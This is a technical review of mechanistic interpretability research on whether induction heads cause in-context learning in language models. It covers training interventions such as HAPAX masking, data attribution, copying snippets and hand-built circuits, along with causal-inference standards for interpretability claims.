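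| Type of task | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8 tasks) | 25.1 | 30.0 | 23.2 | 34.8 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 36.1 | 41.8 | 36.1 | 41.9 |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 21.4 | 24.9 | 16.5 | 28.3 |
| Translation (8) | 9.6 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 41.2 | 23.2 | 12.7 | 55.6 |
| All (34) | 23.0 | 25.2 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

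The HAPAX model leads by about 4 points in translation and about 6 in word forms and meanings on either test. Some of this lead may also come from avoiding repeats, since a normal model sometimes repeats a word from the prompt, which is always wrong on these tasks. But avoiding repeats isn't enough to produce "went" from "go", so the HAPAX model must have inferred the task from the examples. It did so at least as well as a model that had gone through the phase change.

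The stricter variant gives weaker support. It beat the normal model on only 7 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, or 16 of 26 with the answer excluded. It did much worse on plurals, for example, scoring 35 percent against the normal model's 62. These tasks may need some form of copying, or the variant may have done worse only because it lost more than half of its training signal. On translation, however, it did better than both other models in all but one language, perhaps because a word and its translation seldom look similar enough for the rule to mask them. It also matched the normal model on capitals at 29.6 percent, although it could hardly copy at all.

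Abstractive accuracy also developed on the same schedule with and without HAPAX. In two further pairs of runs, models trained each way stayed below 3 percent on the target-excluded test until step 3,000 and then improved together. The normal models had gone through the phase change well before then. If the phase change had been a step toward abstractive learning, the models that skipped it should have improved later than the normal ones.

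### Splitting the token-loss difference

Measured by the token-loss difference, the HAPAX models were getting worse at in-context learning while their accuracy on abstractive tasks was rising. In the two further pairs of runs, the difference rose to about 0.45 nats by step 1,600 in the normal models and then settled at 0.42. In the HAPAX models it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning the 500th token was harder to predict than the 50th.

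The explanation lies in the mixture of tokens. Let c(n) be the share of texts in which the nth token completes a pair that has occurred before, C(n) the average loss on those copyable tokens and N(n) the average loss on the others. Then

L(n) = c(n) × C(n) + (1 − c(n)) × N(n)

A longer text contains more pairs that can recur, so c(n) rises with n. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10 percent of tokens are copyable at the 50th position and 30 percent at the 500th. The normal model predicts copyable tokens well, the HAPAX model has learned to avoid them, and the two are equally good at everything else:

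| | Normal model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on copyable tokens, at either position | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Loss on other tokens, at the 50th | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Loss on other tokens, at the 500th | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Average loss at the 50th | 2.98 | 3.28 |
| Average loss at the 500th | 2.47 | 3.37 |
| Token-loss difference | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| Token-loss difference on other tokens only | 0.10 | 0.10 |

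In this example, neither model copies better at the later position than at the earlier one. Copyable tokens are more common at the later position, which is the main reason the token-loss difference is large in the normal model and negative in the HAPAX model.

Şahin and colleagues measured the real counterpart of the last row by using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completes an earlier pair. On these tokens, the normal model's token-loss difference improved gradually over training, with no sudden jump, and the revision found no statistically significant difference between the two models. The HAPAX model had lower loss at both positions, but it had an advantage because it had learned that the next token never completes an earlier pair, and the texts were selected to make this true at those positions.

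Earlier work on longer texts suggests the same. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) compared models' predictions before and after doubling the amount of preceding text they were given. The prediction of a token improved more when the short sequence ending in that token appeared more often in the added text.

This changes how to interpret the correlation that Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 between induction heads and the jump in in-context learning. They thought the phase change might have brought several mechanisms for using context at once. If it had, tokens that copying can't predict should also have become easier to predict at that point, and they didn't. A shared cause therefore looks less likely than it did in 2022. But the jump was in predicting repeated text, which is what induction heads do by definition, so it is good evidence that they explain this part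 of in-context learning but poor evidence that they explain the rest.

Masking removes the reward for every mechanism that helps predict a repeated pair. For example, a recurring name may become more likely because the model has encoded who the text is about, without any head matching the preceding token. The absence of the jump in the HAPAX model shows that the jump depends on repeated pairs, but it does not show that induction heads produce all of the gain on them.

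The tokens that remain at the 500th position are also harder to predict than those that remain at the 50th. At the 50th token, a common phrase such as "of the" may be occurring for the first time, so it stays in the sample. By the 500th, it has usually occurred already and is excluded, which leaves a larger share of unusual tokens. The token-loss difference on non-copyable tokens therefore underestimates how much the context helps with them. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the two models, since both are tested on the same tokens, and for the absence of a sudden jump. But the split cannot be used to calculate what share of in-context learning consists of copying.

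### How far the result goes

The HAPAX model still had some induction, with about a third of the normal model's accuracy on random repetition and one very strong prefix-matching head. The experiment shows that abstractive learning doesn't need the normal number of strong induction heads or their sudden appearance, but it doesn't rule out that a few weak ones are enough. The stricter variant's results make this less likely for capitals and translation, though not for the tasks on which it did badly.

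The masking rule also applies only to exact repeats, whereas Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models work with looser matches. Feucht and colleagues identified concept induction heads, which copy the meanings of whole words, and these scored similarly in models trained with and without HAPAX. If these heads count as induction heads, abstractive learning may still depend on induction.

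The detailed comparisons use one pair of training runs at each size. The significance tests account for the choice of questions but not for chance differences between runs, so a lead on any single task could disappear with different starting weights. Two additional pairs, trained for 18,000 steps on different hardware, showed the same general pattern. The normal models had eight and nine heads with prefix-matching scores above 80 percent, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models.

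Accuracy was low throughout. Both main models scored below 10 percent on eight of the 26 non-translation tasks, and a tie that close to zero is weak evidence that the models are equally capable. The models also wrote poorly. Another language model rated 100 text samples from each and marked 84 percent of the normal model's as not fluent, largely because they were repetitive. Training stopped soon after function-vector heads usually emerge, so longer training might open a gap in either direction.

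### Learning without induction heads and using them

Even a perfect version of the experiment would not show whether a normally trained model relies on induction heads. Suppose that a model can learn to name capitals either with induction heads or without them. Normal training might favor using induction heads because the model has already developed most of that mechanism from repeated text. A model trained with HAPAX lacks that advantage, so it learns the other method and reaches the same accuracy. Induction heads are then unnecessary for learning the task, yet removing them from the normally trained model would destroy its ability to name capitals.

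The opposite can also happen if induction heads help function-vector heads form and then become unnecessary. Ablation and HAPAX can't replace each other, because ablation tests what a model needs once it is trained, while HAPAX tests what it needs in order to learn.

When researchers block one way of copying during training, models tend to develop another. Before settling on HAPAX, the team penalized the prefix-matching attention pattern. The model stopped using the pattern but kept copying by reading the information from a neighboring position. In a model with 160 million parameters, the team also reset any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, and the model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), changes to the training data that weakened some induction heads in a model of that size strengthened others.

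A model can also develop fewer induction heads because it has a better way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a separate component for copying from the context. On random sequences of 64 tokens repeated once, these models copied more accurately than ordinary models but had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX models' accuracy fell more gradually as the team removed more of these heads. The normal model may therefore have used the induction circuit, or something else that starts with these heads, for tasks that the HAPAX models handled in a more distributed way. Previous-token heads also have other functions, so the damage can't all be attributed to the loss of induction.

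The two models were otherwise similar. Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX, which is evidence that they don't have to develop out of strong induction heads. Şahin and colleagues also found that function-vector heads mattered more for abstractive accuracy than heads with high prefix-matching scores, which agrees with the exclusion ablations in larger models. The two kinds of experiment have different weaknesses, and together they make it unlikely that abstractive few-shot learning develops from literal induction or relies mainly on it in finished models. A direct check would apply exclusion ablation to the normal model from this experiment and measure how much accuracy falls on questions with unique answers, such as plurals and translations, where copying a label can't help.

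## Strengthening or weakening induction heads through training data

HAPAX changed what a model was rewarded for predicting. Researchers can also leave out some training texts, repeat others or add text that rewards copying, and then check whether in-context learning changes along with the induction heads. The difficulty is that the whole model learns from the same data, so a change to the data can affect in-context learning in two ways:

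- data → induction heads → in-context learning
- data → everything else the model learns → in-context learning

Suppose a change to the data raises the heads' induction score by a, each unit of that score adds b to in-context learning, and the change adds c by other routes. Then

change in in-context learning = a × b + c

Dividing the change in in-context learning by the change in the induction heads gives the heads' effect only if the new training data affects in-context learning solely through the heads. For example, repeating certain texts might raise a model's best prefix-matching score by 0.10 and its token-loss difference by 0.05 nats. If the heads produce the whole gain, their effect is 0.5 nats per unit of prefix-matching score. If other parts of the model produce 0.04 nats of it, the heads' effect is only 0.1 nats per unit, but the measurements are the same. The error in the estimate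 is the other parts' contribution divided by the change in the heads, so a change to the data isolates the heads' effect only if it alters the heads substantially and alters little else that in-context learning depends on.

### Tracing induction heads to training texts

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes a way to find the texts that do most to form a particular head. The team applied it to Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters:

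1. **Choose a head and a period.** The team picked a strong induction head in each model and the part of training in which it forms. In the smallest model this was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which cover about a million training sequences.
2. **Measure its copying.** On random sequences that repeat, they measured how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token due to come next.
3. **Score every text.** They estimated how this measure would change if a given text counted slightly more in training.
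4. **Retrain.** They trained the model again, either ignoring the highest-scoring texts (roughly a tenth of the total) or adding extra copies of them.

The third step uses an influence function:

influence of text z = −g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ p

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on the text, p is the gradient of the head's copying measure, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves in different directions. All three are computed over only the head's own weights. Training on the text moves these weights roughly in the direction −g(z), so the score is high when this makes the head copy more strongly.

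Ignoring the chosen texts delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random texts had little effect. The chosen texts affected how quickly the heads formed more than how strong they became, since the heads eventually reached similar scores either way. Induction scores kept rising even when the team ignored 95 percent of the texts during part of the formation period.

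The team also tracked a version of the token-loss difference on Wikipedia articles, comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average loss over the first 50. This difference rose when they strengthened the induction heads and fell when they weakened them. They call this "direct causal evidence" of a link between induction heads and in-context learning, but accept that hidden confounders remain possible.

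### Could the texts work by another route?

The experiment shows that the data caused both changes, but not that one change caused the other. The highest-scoring texts are extremely repetitive, and include encoded data in XML files, LaTeX, code and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. Training on them favors any mechanism that helps predict repetition, including MLP layers and heads that track which words are common in a text. The influence score covers one head's weights, but retraining updates every weight in the model.

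One control partly addresses this. The team assembled other texts with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences, and also accounted for the texts' predictability and source. These matched texts strengthened the heads less than the chosen ones did, so repeats alone don't explain the chosen texts' effect on induction heads. But the comparison covers only the heads' scores, not the token-loss difference. If the matched texts improved that difference just as much, the improvement couldn't come mainly through the heads.

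Training on more XML and less prose might also improve the score simply by making the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article harder to predict. But repeating the chosen texts barely changed the average loss on Wikipedia text, so a large shift of this kind is unlikely.

A more direct check would be to remove the strengthened heads from the retrained models and see whether the models lose their advantage. The team removed the main head during an artificial copying test, and the resulting drop in performance closely tracked the head's prefix-matching score through training. This confirms that the head copies, but not that it produces the gain on Wikipedia text.

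Artificial training text might also help separate the routes, since it offers little else to learn. The team had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 highest-scoring texts and write programs that generate new examples. Adding these examples raised induction scores by 10 to 16 percent across the four model sizes. The team reported no token-loss difference for these runs.

### Changing how much repeated tokens count

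Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, left the texts alone and changed how much each token counts toward the loss. Their model has 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. For each token in a large sample of training text, they estimated how each head would respond if that token counted slightly more, a quantity they call susceptibility. Suppose χ is a table of these susceptibilities, with a row for each head and a column for each token. Then, for small changes,

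change in the heads ≈ χ × change in the tokens' weights

Solving this equation in reverse gives the weights that should produce a desired change in the heads. For the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet used a pattern in χ that separates tokens that complete an earlier sequence from most others. Rare biological terms, for example, stand out from their second appearance onward. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the tokens that best fit this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting.

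Induction heads almost completely failed to form with a weight of 0. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and raised their prefix-matching scores. Models typically had one induction head at the normal weight and often had three at a weight of 4.

Wang and Murfet did not measure in-context learning, but they compared the loss on ordinary text for one model at each setting. The normally trained model had the lowest loss, and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest. The models with weights of 2 and 4 had stronger induction heads than the normal model but higher loss. The extra induction may itself have been harmful, giving repeated tokens more weight may have made the model worse at other things, or both.

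The weight of 0 changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, as well as to repeated sequences. Like HAPAX, it also removes the reward for every mechanism that predicts the affected tokens, not only for induction heads.

### Adding text that rewards copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction in larger models. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet is 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens in either the original or the reverse order. A mixed version picks the order at random. At the start of training, a natural text has a 50 percent chance of being preceded by a snippet, and this chance falls steadily to zero by the end.

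The Bi-Induct experiments used models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, each trained with the same amount of computation as a model of its size trained only on natural text. In the two smaller sizes, the snippets modestly increased induction activity. Slightly more heads had a measurable induction score, and strong induction heads appeared two or three layers lower. At 1 billion parameters, however, the natural-text model had 12 such heads and the model trained on same-order snippets had 6. The paper's claim that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity therefore doesn't fit its largest model well.

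Sabry and Belz measured few-shot accuracy on 19 simple tasks with ten examples each, such as putting a word in capitals, naming the next item in a series or picking the first of three words. They then removed the head with the highest induction score in every layer, or one random head per layer, and recorded the change as a percentage of the model's original accuracy:

| Size and training data | Few-shot accuracy (%) | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
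|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, natural text only | 9.6 | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion, same-order snippets | 7.8 | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 0.5 billion, reversed snippets | 8.4 | −8.3% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 billion, mixed snippets | 10.4 | −12.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 billion, natural text only | 20.0 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion, same-order snippets | 15.2 | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| 1 billion, reversed snippets | 14.7 | −12.9% | +0.7% |
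| 1 billion, mixed snippets | 14.9 | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The snippets did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy, and at 1 billion parameters all three versions lowered it by about 5 points. The natural-text model outperformed the one trained on same-order snippets both on the ten tasks where the answer is one of the words in the question (averaging 20.3 percent against 16.4) and on the other nine (19.8 against 13.8). Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks were nearly the same with and without snippets, but the models scored close to chance on several of them, which makes any difference hard to detect.

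Much of the drop in few-shot accuracy probably comes from training on less natural text, because the snippets replaced some of it to keep computation equal. The 1-billion-parameter models trained on snippets had a perplexity (e raised to the average loss) of 14.9 on natural text, compared with 14.1 for the model trained only on natural text, a difference of 0.06 nats in loss. In the smallest models the gap was at least 0.17 nats.

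The reversed snippets support this explanation, since they displace as much natural text as the same-order snippets without rewarding ordinary induction, and they lowered accuracy about as much. They are not a neutral control, because a model still has to find the earlier copy of a token to predict what follows in reverse. Even so, the harm from losing natural text could easily hide a benefit from stronger heads.

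### Present or necessary

Sabry and Belz distinguish between a mechanism that has emerged and one that is "load-bearing". Attention scores can show that a mechanism is present, but it is load-bearing only if removing it hurts performance. A model could have many heads that attend perfectly to repeated random tokens without relying on any of them for few-shot tasks.

At all three sizes, removing the top induction heads caused the largest percentage drop in the natural-text model. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few important induction heads, while the snippets create more redundant ones.

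The distinction is sound, but the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears. The smallest models answered only about 4 to 5 percent of questions correctly, and removing random heads from the natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17 percent. Shuffling the answers among the examples did not lower these models' accuracy, which suggests that they were not learning the tasks from the examples.

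At 0.5 billion parameters, which model lost more depends on whether one accounts for the effect of removing random heads. Relative to that control, the model trained on same-order snippets lost 14.1 percentage points and the natural-text model lost 10.4. Without the control, the natural-text model lost more.

At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model's performance dropped the most with or without this adjustment, but more of the heads removed from it were induction heads. Sabry and Belz describe removing the top 2 percent of heads in each layer, which with 24 heads per layer works out to one head in each of 30 layers. Only 12 of those 30 heads had a measurable induction score in the natural-text model, and only 6 did in the model trained on same-order snippets. The larger drop could reflect the number of induction heads removed instead of greater dependence on each one, and the comparison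 doesn't separate the two.

A smaller drop also doesn't prove that a model relies less on induction, because the remaining induction heads may compensate for the removed ones. The removed heads may include function-vector heads, since Sabry and Belz did not use exclusion ablation.

At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model's higher accuracy can't come mainly from its greater reliance on the removed heads. Removing them lowers its accuracy from 20.0 to 16.1 percent, which is still above the 15.2 percent that the model trained on same-order snippets reaches with all its heads intact.

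### Installing the circuit directly

Another way to isolate the heads' effect is to change the heads and keep the data the same. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (*What Survives the Reset*, 2026) did this while studying pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on a small dataset before the main training. They first trained a 127-million-parameter model on either natural language, sequences of parts of speech, or an artificial language of matched brackets. They then gave it a new vocabulary, reset the layers tied to the old one, and trained it on different English text.

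The induction circuit survived this reset because it matches tokens by identity rather than meaning. Models that started on English kept their induction heads in nearly the same places across three runs of the main training. In models that skipped the first phase, no induction head appeared in the same place in all three runs, even though those runs started from the same weights outside the vocabulary layers.

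Starting on English also gave a large but temporary advantage, lowering perplexity by up to 45 percent after 10 million words of main training. To find out how much of the advantage came from the induction circuit, Fittschen and colleagues transplanted parts of the pre-pretrained model into a random one. They also replaced the same parts of the pre-pretrained model with random weights. The table gives the share of the advantage that each model had after 30 million words. The circuit heads are two previous-token heads and four induction heads.

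| Parts | Transplanted into a random model | Randomized in the pre-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 97% |

The circuit heads need the first layer because its MLP writes the same signal at every position, which the previous-token heads use to attend by position alone. The first layer and the circuit heads together provide most of the advantage. But they contain 7.7 percent of the model's parameters, and the transplanted weights could carry other useful information from English.

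The team therefore built a circuit by hand in a random model. They used measurements of the pre-pretrained model, such as how strongly its heads respond to position, but copied none of its weights. Before any training, the four induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81. After 30 million words, the model's perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the pre-pretrained model and 88.4 for one that started from random weights alone. The circuit lowered the average loss by about 0.23 nats without any training on other data.

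This comes closest to isolating the effect of the induction circuit, since the models had the same main training data and the hand-built circuit contained no knowledge of English. However, Fittschen and colleagues measured average loss and did not test in-context learning. Much of the gain presumably comes from predicting repeated text, but a model that doesn't have to learn the circuit might also learn other things sooner.

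The advantage shrank as the models without induction heads formed their own, between about 15 and 30 million words. After 300 million words, the models that had started on English were only 0.8 percent ahead, which is within the noise. Induction heads may still have been contributing, but both sets of models had them by then, so comparing the two could no longer reveal their effect. Models that had started on the bracket language kept a 3 percent advantage, even though that first phase had given them no induction heads, so pre-pretraining can also help without producing induction heads.

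### Do the results conflict?

At first sight, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* links stronger induction heads to better in-context learning while Bi-Induct finds no such link. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Experiment | Parameters | Change to induction | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | 14 to 160 million | Weakened or strengthened | Token-loss difference, while the heads were forming |
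| Wang and Murfet | 3 million | Nearly prevented or strengthened | Average loss, throughout training |
| Sabry and Belz | 0.13 to 1 billion | Meant to strengthen it | Few-shot accuracy, at the end of training |
| Fittschen and colleagues | 127 million | Installed before main training | Average loss, after different amounts of training |

The choice of measure alone could explain the difference, because in the exclusion ablations on larger models, induction heads were more closely linked to the token-loss difference than to few-shot accuracy.

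Model size is a less convincing explanation, because the largest model in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* is about the same size as the smallest in the Bi-Induct experiment. But the smallest Bi-Induct models could hardly do the few-shot tasks, so no single model size allows a useful comparison between the two experiments.

Timing probably matters more. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start to form after about 110 million tokens with the batch and context sizes that Sabry and Belz used. That is about 4 percent of the way through training for their smallest model and less than 1 percent for their largest. The formula is only a rough guide here, but it predicts about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words, for the reset study's models without pre-pretraining, which fits what the team observed. If the snippets helped a model form induction heads earlier, the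 benefit could have disappeared long before Sabry and Belz tested the model.

Finding no gain from strengthening induction is weak evidence that a model could do without it. Suppose the token-loss difference rises with a model's best prefix-matching score up to 0.5 and then levels off. Raising the score from 0.8 to 0.9 would have no effect, but lowering it from 0.8 to 0 would remove the whole benefit. Most models trained on ordinary text may already be at the point where more induction no longer helps, because copying helps predict that text.

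These results don't conflict, because strengthening induction heads while they form may improve a model's use of repeated text for a time without improving its few-shot accuracy later. None of the four experiments measured both in the same models.

Researchers could use the hand-built circuit for part of that test, by comparing the token-loss difference in models with and without it before the models without it form their own induction heads. The circuit would be less useful for studying few-shot learning. In the HAPAX experiment, accuracy on abstractive tasks began to rise only after the normally trained models already had induction heads, so the circuit's head start is largely gone by the time few-shot ability can be measured. Testing whether few-shot learning depends on these heads requires keeping them out of the model for much longer, without changing what the rest of the model learns.

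## What each kind of experiment can establish

Many of the experiments on induction heads seem to conflict because they measured different quantities. "Induction heads explain most in-context learning" could mean that removing them from a trained model would eliminate most of its in-context learning, or that a model trained without them would never have acquired it. Causal inference, the study of how to establish cause and effect from data, has terms for distinguishing such claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argued in *Position* (February 2026) that researchers studying the inner workings of language models should adopt them.

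### Estimands and identification

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question if someone could compute it perfectly. For a finished model, one possible estimand is

share lost = (D(intact) − D(heads removed)) / D(intact)

where D is the token-loss difference. This is still incomplete until the researcher specifies the model and checkpoint, the heads that count, what replaces their output, and whether other components may react. A claim about development needs a different estimand, which compares two training runs:

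effect on development = D(normal training) − D(training in which induction heads can't form)

The two can differ greatly in the same model, since a model may rely on heads that it could have learned to do without.

Data identify an estimand if, together with stated assumptions, they are consistent with only one value of it. Collecting more data reduces noise, but it doesn't help when two explanations predict the same data. For example, if induction and another mechanism emerge at the same time during training, the training curves look the same whether induction supplies 10 or 90 percent of the gain.

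Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well an equivalence class. They compare the problem to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't show which one it is, but a magnet will. Induction heads and function-vector heads are similarly hard to tell apart by observation because both attend to the answers in a few-shot prompt. Exclusion ablation distinguished them by showing that removing one kind has a different effect from removing the other.

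### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels:

- Association concerns what occurs together. Do snapshots with stronger induction heads also have a larger token-loss difference?
- Intervention concerns the effect of changing something. Does the average token-loss difference fall when an experimenter removes the heads?
- A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. A model correctly predicted the end of "Dursleys" in a particular sentence. Would it have done so without its induction heads?

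Pearl's notation distinguishes the lower two levels. Let H be the strength of the induction heads and D the token-loss difference. P(D | H = h) is the distribution of D in models whose heads happen to have strength h, while P(D | do(H = h)) is its distribution when an experimenter sets the heads to that strength. If learning composition produces both strong heads and a large token-loss difference, the first distribution can change with h even if the second does not.

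Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one. A counterfactual claim is the most demanding because it requires inferring the circumstances of the original case, changing one thing, and working out what follows with those circumstances held fixed. An experimenter can run a language model on the same text again without the heads, but must still decide what else to hold fixed. Olsson and colleagues froze the attention of the remaining heads, and letting it change could have given a different answer for the same token. Joshi and colleagues leave open when this kind of experiment amounts to a true counterfactual.

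They also argue that calling a component "the mechanism" implies that it is necessary and unique, which an average effect can't establish. The majority claim doesn't have to go that far. It can be limited to the share of an average token-loss difference that disappears when someone removes certain heads, which is a claim at the level of intervention. This would be less exciting than claiming to have found the mechanism of in-context learning, but an experiment could settle it.

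### The cases compared

Ablation can give a clear result when the task suits the mechanism. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial token sequences. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance performance. The largest did much worse but stayed above chance, so it may have had another way to predict the sequences. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

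The table compares this experiment with the main ones on language models.

| Case and what changed | Model size | Measure | Confound removed | Confound left | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues: nothing, snapshots only | 1 to 40 layers, up to 13 billion parameters | Token-loss difference | Chance, scheduled changes to training settings | Another mechanism forming at the same time | Induction heads and the jump are connected |
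| Olsson and colleagues: smeared keys | 1 and 2 layers | Token-loss difference | Composition between layers as the cause | Smearing affects every head | Making induction easier brings on the jump in small models |
| Olsson and colleagues: single heads removed | 1 to 6 layers | Token-loss difference | Coincidence in timing | Interactions with MLP layers, where present | Without MLP layers, induction heads perform the last step of nearly all the measured learning |
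| Bansal and colleagues: heads removed in order of importance | 66 billion | Few-shot accuracy | None specific to induction | Other functions of the same heads | Important heads overlap with induction heads |
| Crosbie and Shutova: top induction heads removed or blocked | 8 and 20 billion | Few-shot accuracy | General damage from losing heads | Overlap with function-vector heads | Heads with this attention pattern matter when the answer is a label in the prompt |
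| *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*: all induction heads removed | 0.5 to 3 billion | Accuracy on artificial sequences | General damage from losing heads | Other functions of the same heads | The two smaller models need these heads for this task |
| Feucht and colleagues: token or concept induction heads removed | About 7 to 8 billion | Copying, translation and similar tasks | Mixing of literal and meaning-based copying | Heads that do both | Mostly different heads copy tokens and meanings |
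| Yin and Steinhardt: exclusion ablation | 70 million to 7 billion | Few-shot accuracy, token-loss difference | Overlap with the top function-vector heads | Abstract induction in the spared heads | Above a billion parameters, specialists in literal matching add little to few-shot accuracy |
| Şahin and colleagues: no reward for exact copying | 1 and 2.8 billion | Few-shot accuracy, token-loss difference | The usual surge of induction heads as a necessary stage | Remaining induction, looser matching | Abstractive learning can develop without that surge |
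| *Mechanistic Data Attribution*: texts left out or repeated | 14 to 160 million | Version of the token-loss difference | Changing the amount of text | Other effects of the same texts | The same texts promote induction heads and the use of context |
| Sabry and Belz: copying snippets added | 0.13 to 1 billion | Few-shot accuracy | Unequal computation | Less natural text | Extra practice at copying need not improve few-shot accuracy |
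| Fittschen and colleagues: circuit built before training | 127 million | None, only average loss | Knowledge carried over from other text | Faster learning of other things | The circuit speeds up early training |

Only the experiments that removed heads from small models without MLP layers support a claim about nearly all of the measured in-context learning. The experiments on larger models eliminate confounds that the 2022 team couldn't, but support narrower claims.

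A claim can't validly combine "nearly all" from one row with the model size from another. Pearl and others call a causal effect transportable if researchers can justify applying it in a new setting after accounting for how that setting differs from the original. The 2022 argument from continuity didn't account for such differences. It relied on the assumption that induction's share of in-context learning stays about the same when models have MLP layers and many more heads, which couldn't be tested with the measurements that looked alike at every size.

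### An audit of stated assumptions

In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position* (the two papers differ in their subtitles), proposed that interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as papers in econometrics usually do. They audited ten papers, which they had deliberately chosen to cover several methods and did not present as a representative sample. The 2022 paper on induction heads was not among them. One coder rated each paper on four questions:

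| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for identifying the effect? | None did both. Two made an explicit causal claim without a basis and eight implied one |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a dedicated section. Six discussed them in part and four not at all |
| Does the paper test whether they might be false? | None had a full test. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis |
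| Does it use a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions? | Five did, three did in part and two did not |

A validation score might measure the size of an ablation's effect or how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behavior. Lin and Liu argue that such a score shows that something changed, but not why. If removing induction heads halves few-shot accuracy, the drop could come from losing induction or from losing some other function of those heads.

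They also had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, but this result adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. Either 19 or 26 of the papers relied on a validation score, depending on how the team resolved disagreements. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

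A paper can also discuss a problem without listing it as an assumption. Lin and Liu criticize the original study of the John and Mary task for ignoring parallel pathways. Joshi and colleagues cite that study as evidence that other circuits can produce the same behavior.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu would require a paper to state in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect, and number its assumptions. For each core assumption, it should offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it. It should also explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For the claim that removing induction heads reveals their share of in-context learning, the list would include at least these assumptions:

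1. The removed heads include all those that perform induction.
2. They do nothing else that helps the model use context.
3. No other component takes over when they are gone.
4. The chosen measure captures the kind of in-context learning in the claim.

Later work gave reasons to doubt all four in larger models. Heads that match by meaning can score low on random tokens, and some induction heads have other functions. Backup heads can compensate for ablated ones, and the ranking of heads by token-loss difference differs from their ranking by few-shot accuracy.

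The 2022 paper meets part of this standard. Its abstract separates causal from correlational evidence, and the main text discusses several confounds. But the paper has no explicit list of assumptions and never states the second assumption.

### Claims that outrun their evidence

Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of claims instead. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim two levels on Pearl's scale, one for the method and one for the language. Ablation, for example, counts as intervention, but "the circuit" counts as counterfactual because it implies that no other circuit would do. The gap is

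gap = max(0, level of the claim − level of the method)

Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5 percent had a gap, and 12.4 percent had a gap of two levels. Excluding gaps that rested only on conventional wording, such as "the circuit", lowered the share with any gap to 47 percent.

That range understates the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did most of the original coding with human oversight. When seven models coded the same claims from fixed instructions, the proportion with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 percent. Agreement on the level of the language (α = 0.56) fell below the team's preset threshold of 0.6. The paper also places "encodes" inconsistently on its scale, as a counterfactual claim in the coding guide but as an association in the checklist it offers to researchers.

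The guide also ignores hedges when it assigns a level. The 2022 abstract suggested that induction heads "might constitute the mechanism" for most in-context learning in large models. Under the guide, "the mechanism" is a counterfactual claim even with "might", so with only correlational evidence it would have the maximum gap of two. That seems harsh for an abstract that calls its evidence preliminary and indirect. Joshi and colleagues say they were measuring how readers could misunderstand a claim, not what its authors intended or whether the finding was wrong.

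Their checklist would require a researcher making the majority claim to define the quantity being estimated, word the claim to match the evidence, list the alternatives that remain and state where the claim applies. For example, a researcher could claim that removing certain heads from one model halves its token-loss difference on web text, and that the result held for two kinds of replacement. To call those heads the mechanism, the researcher would also have to test whether they can produce the effect on their own and whether other heads can produce it without them.

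### Controls that match everything except induction

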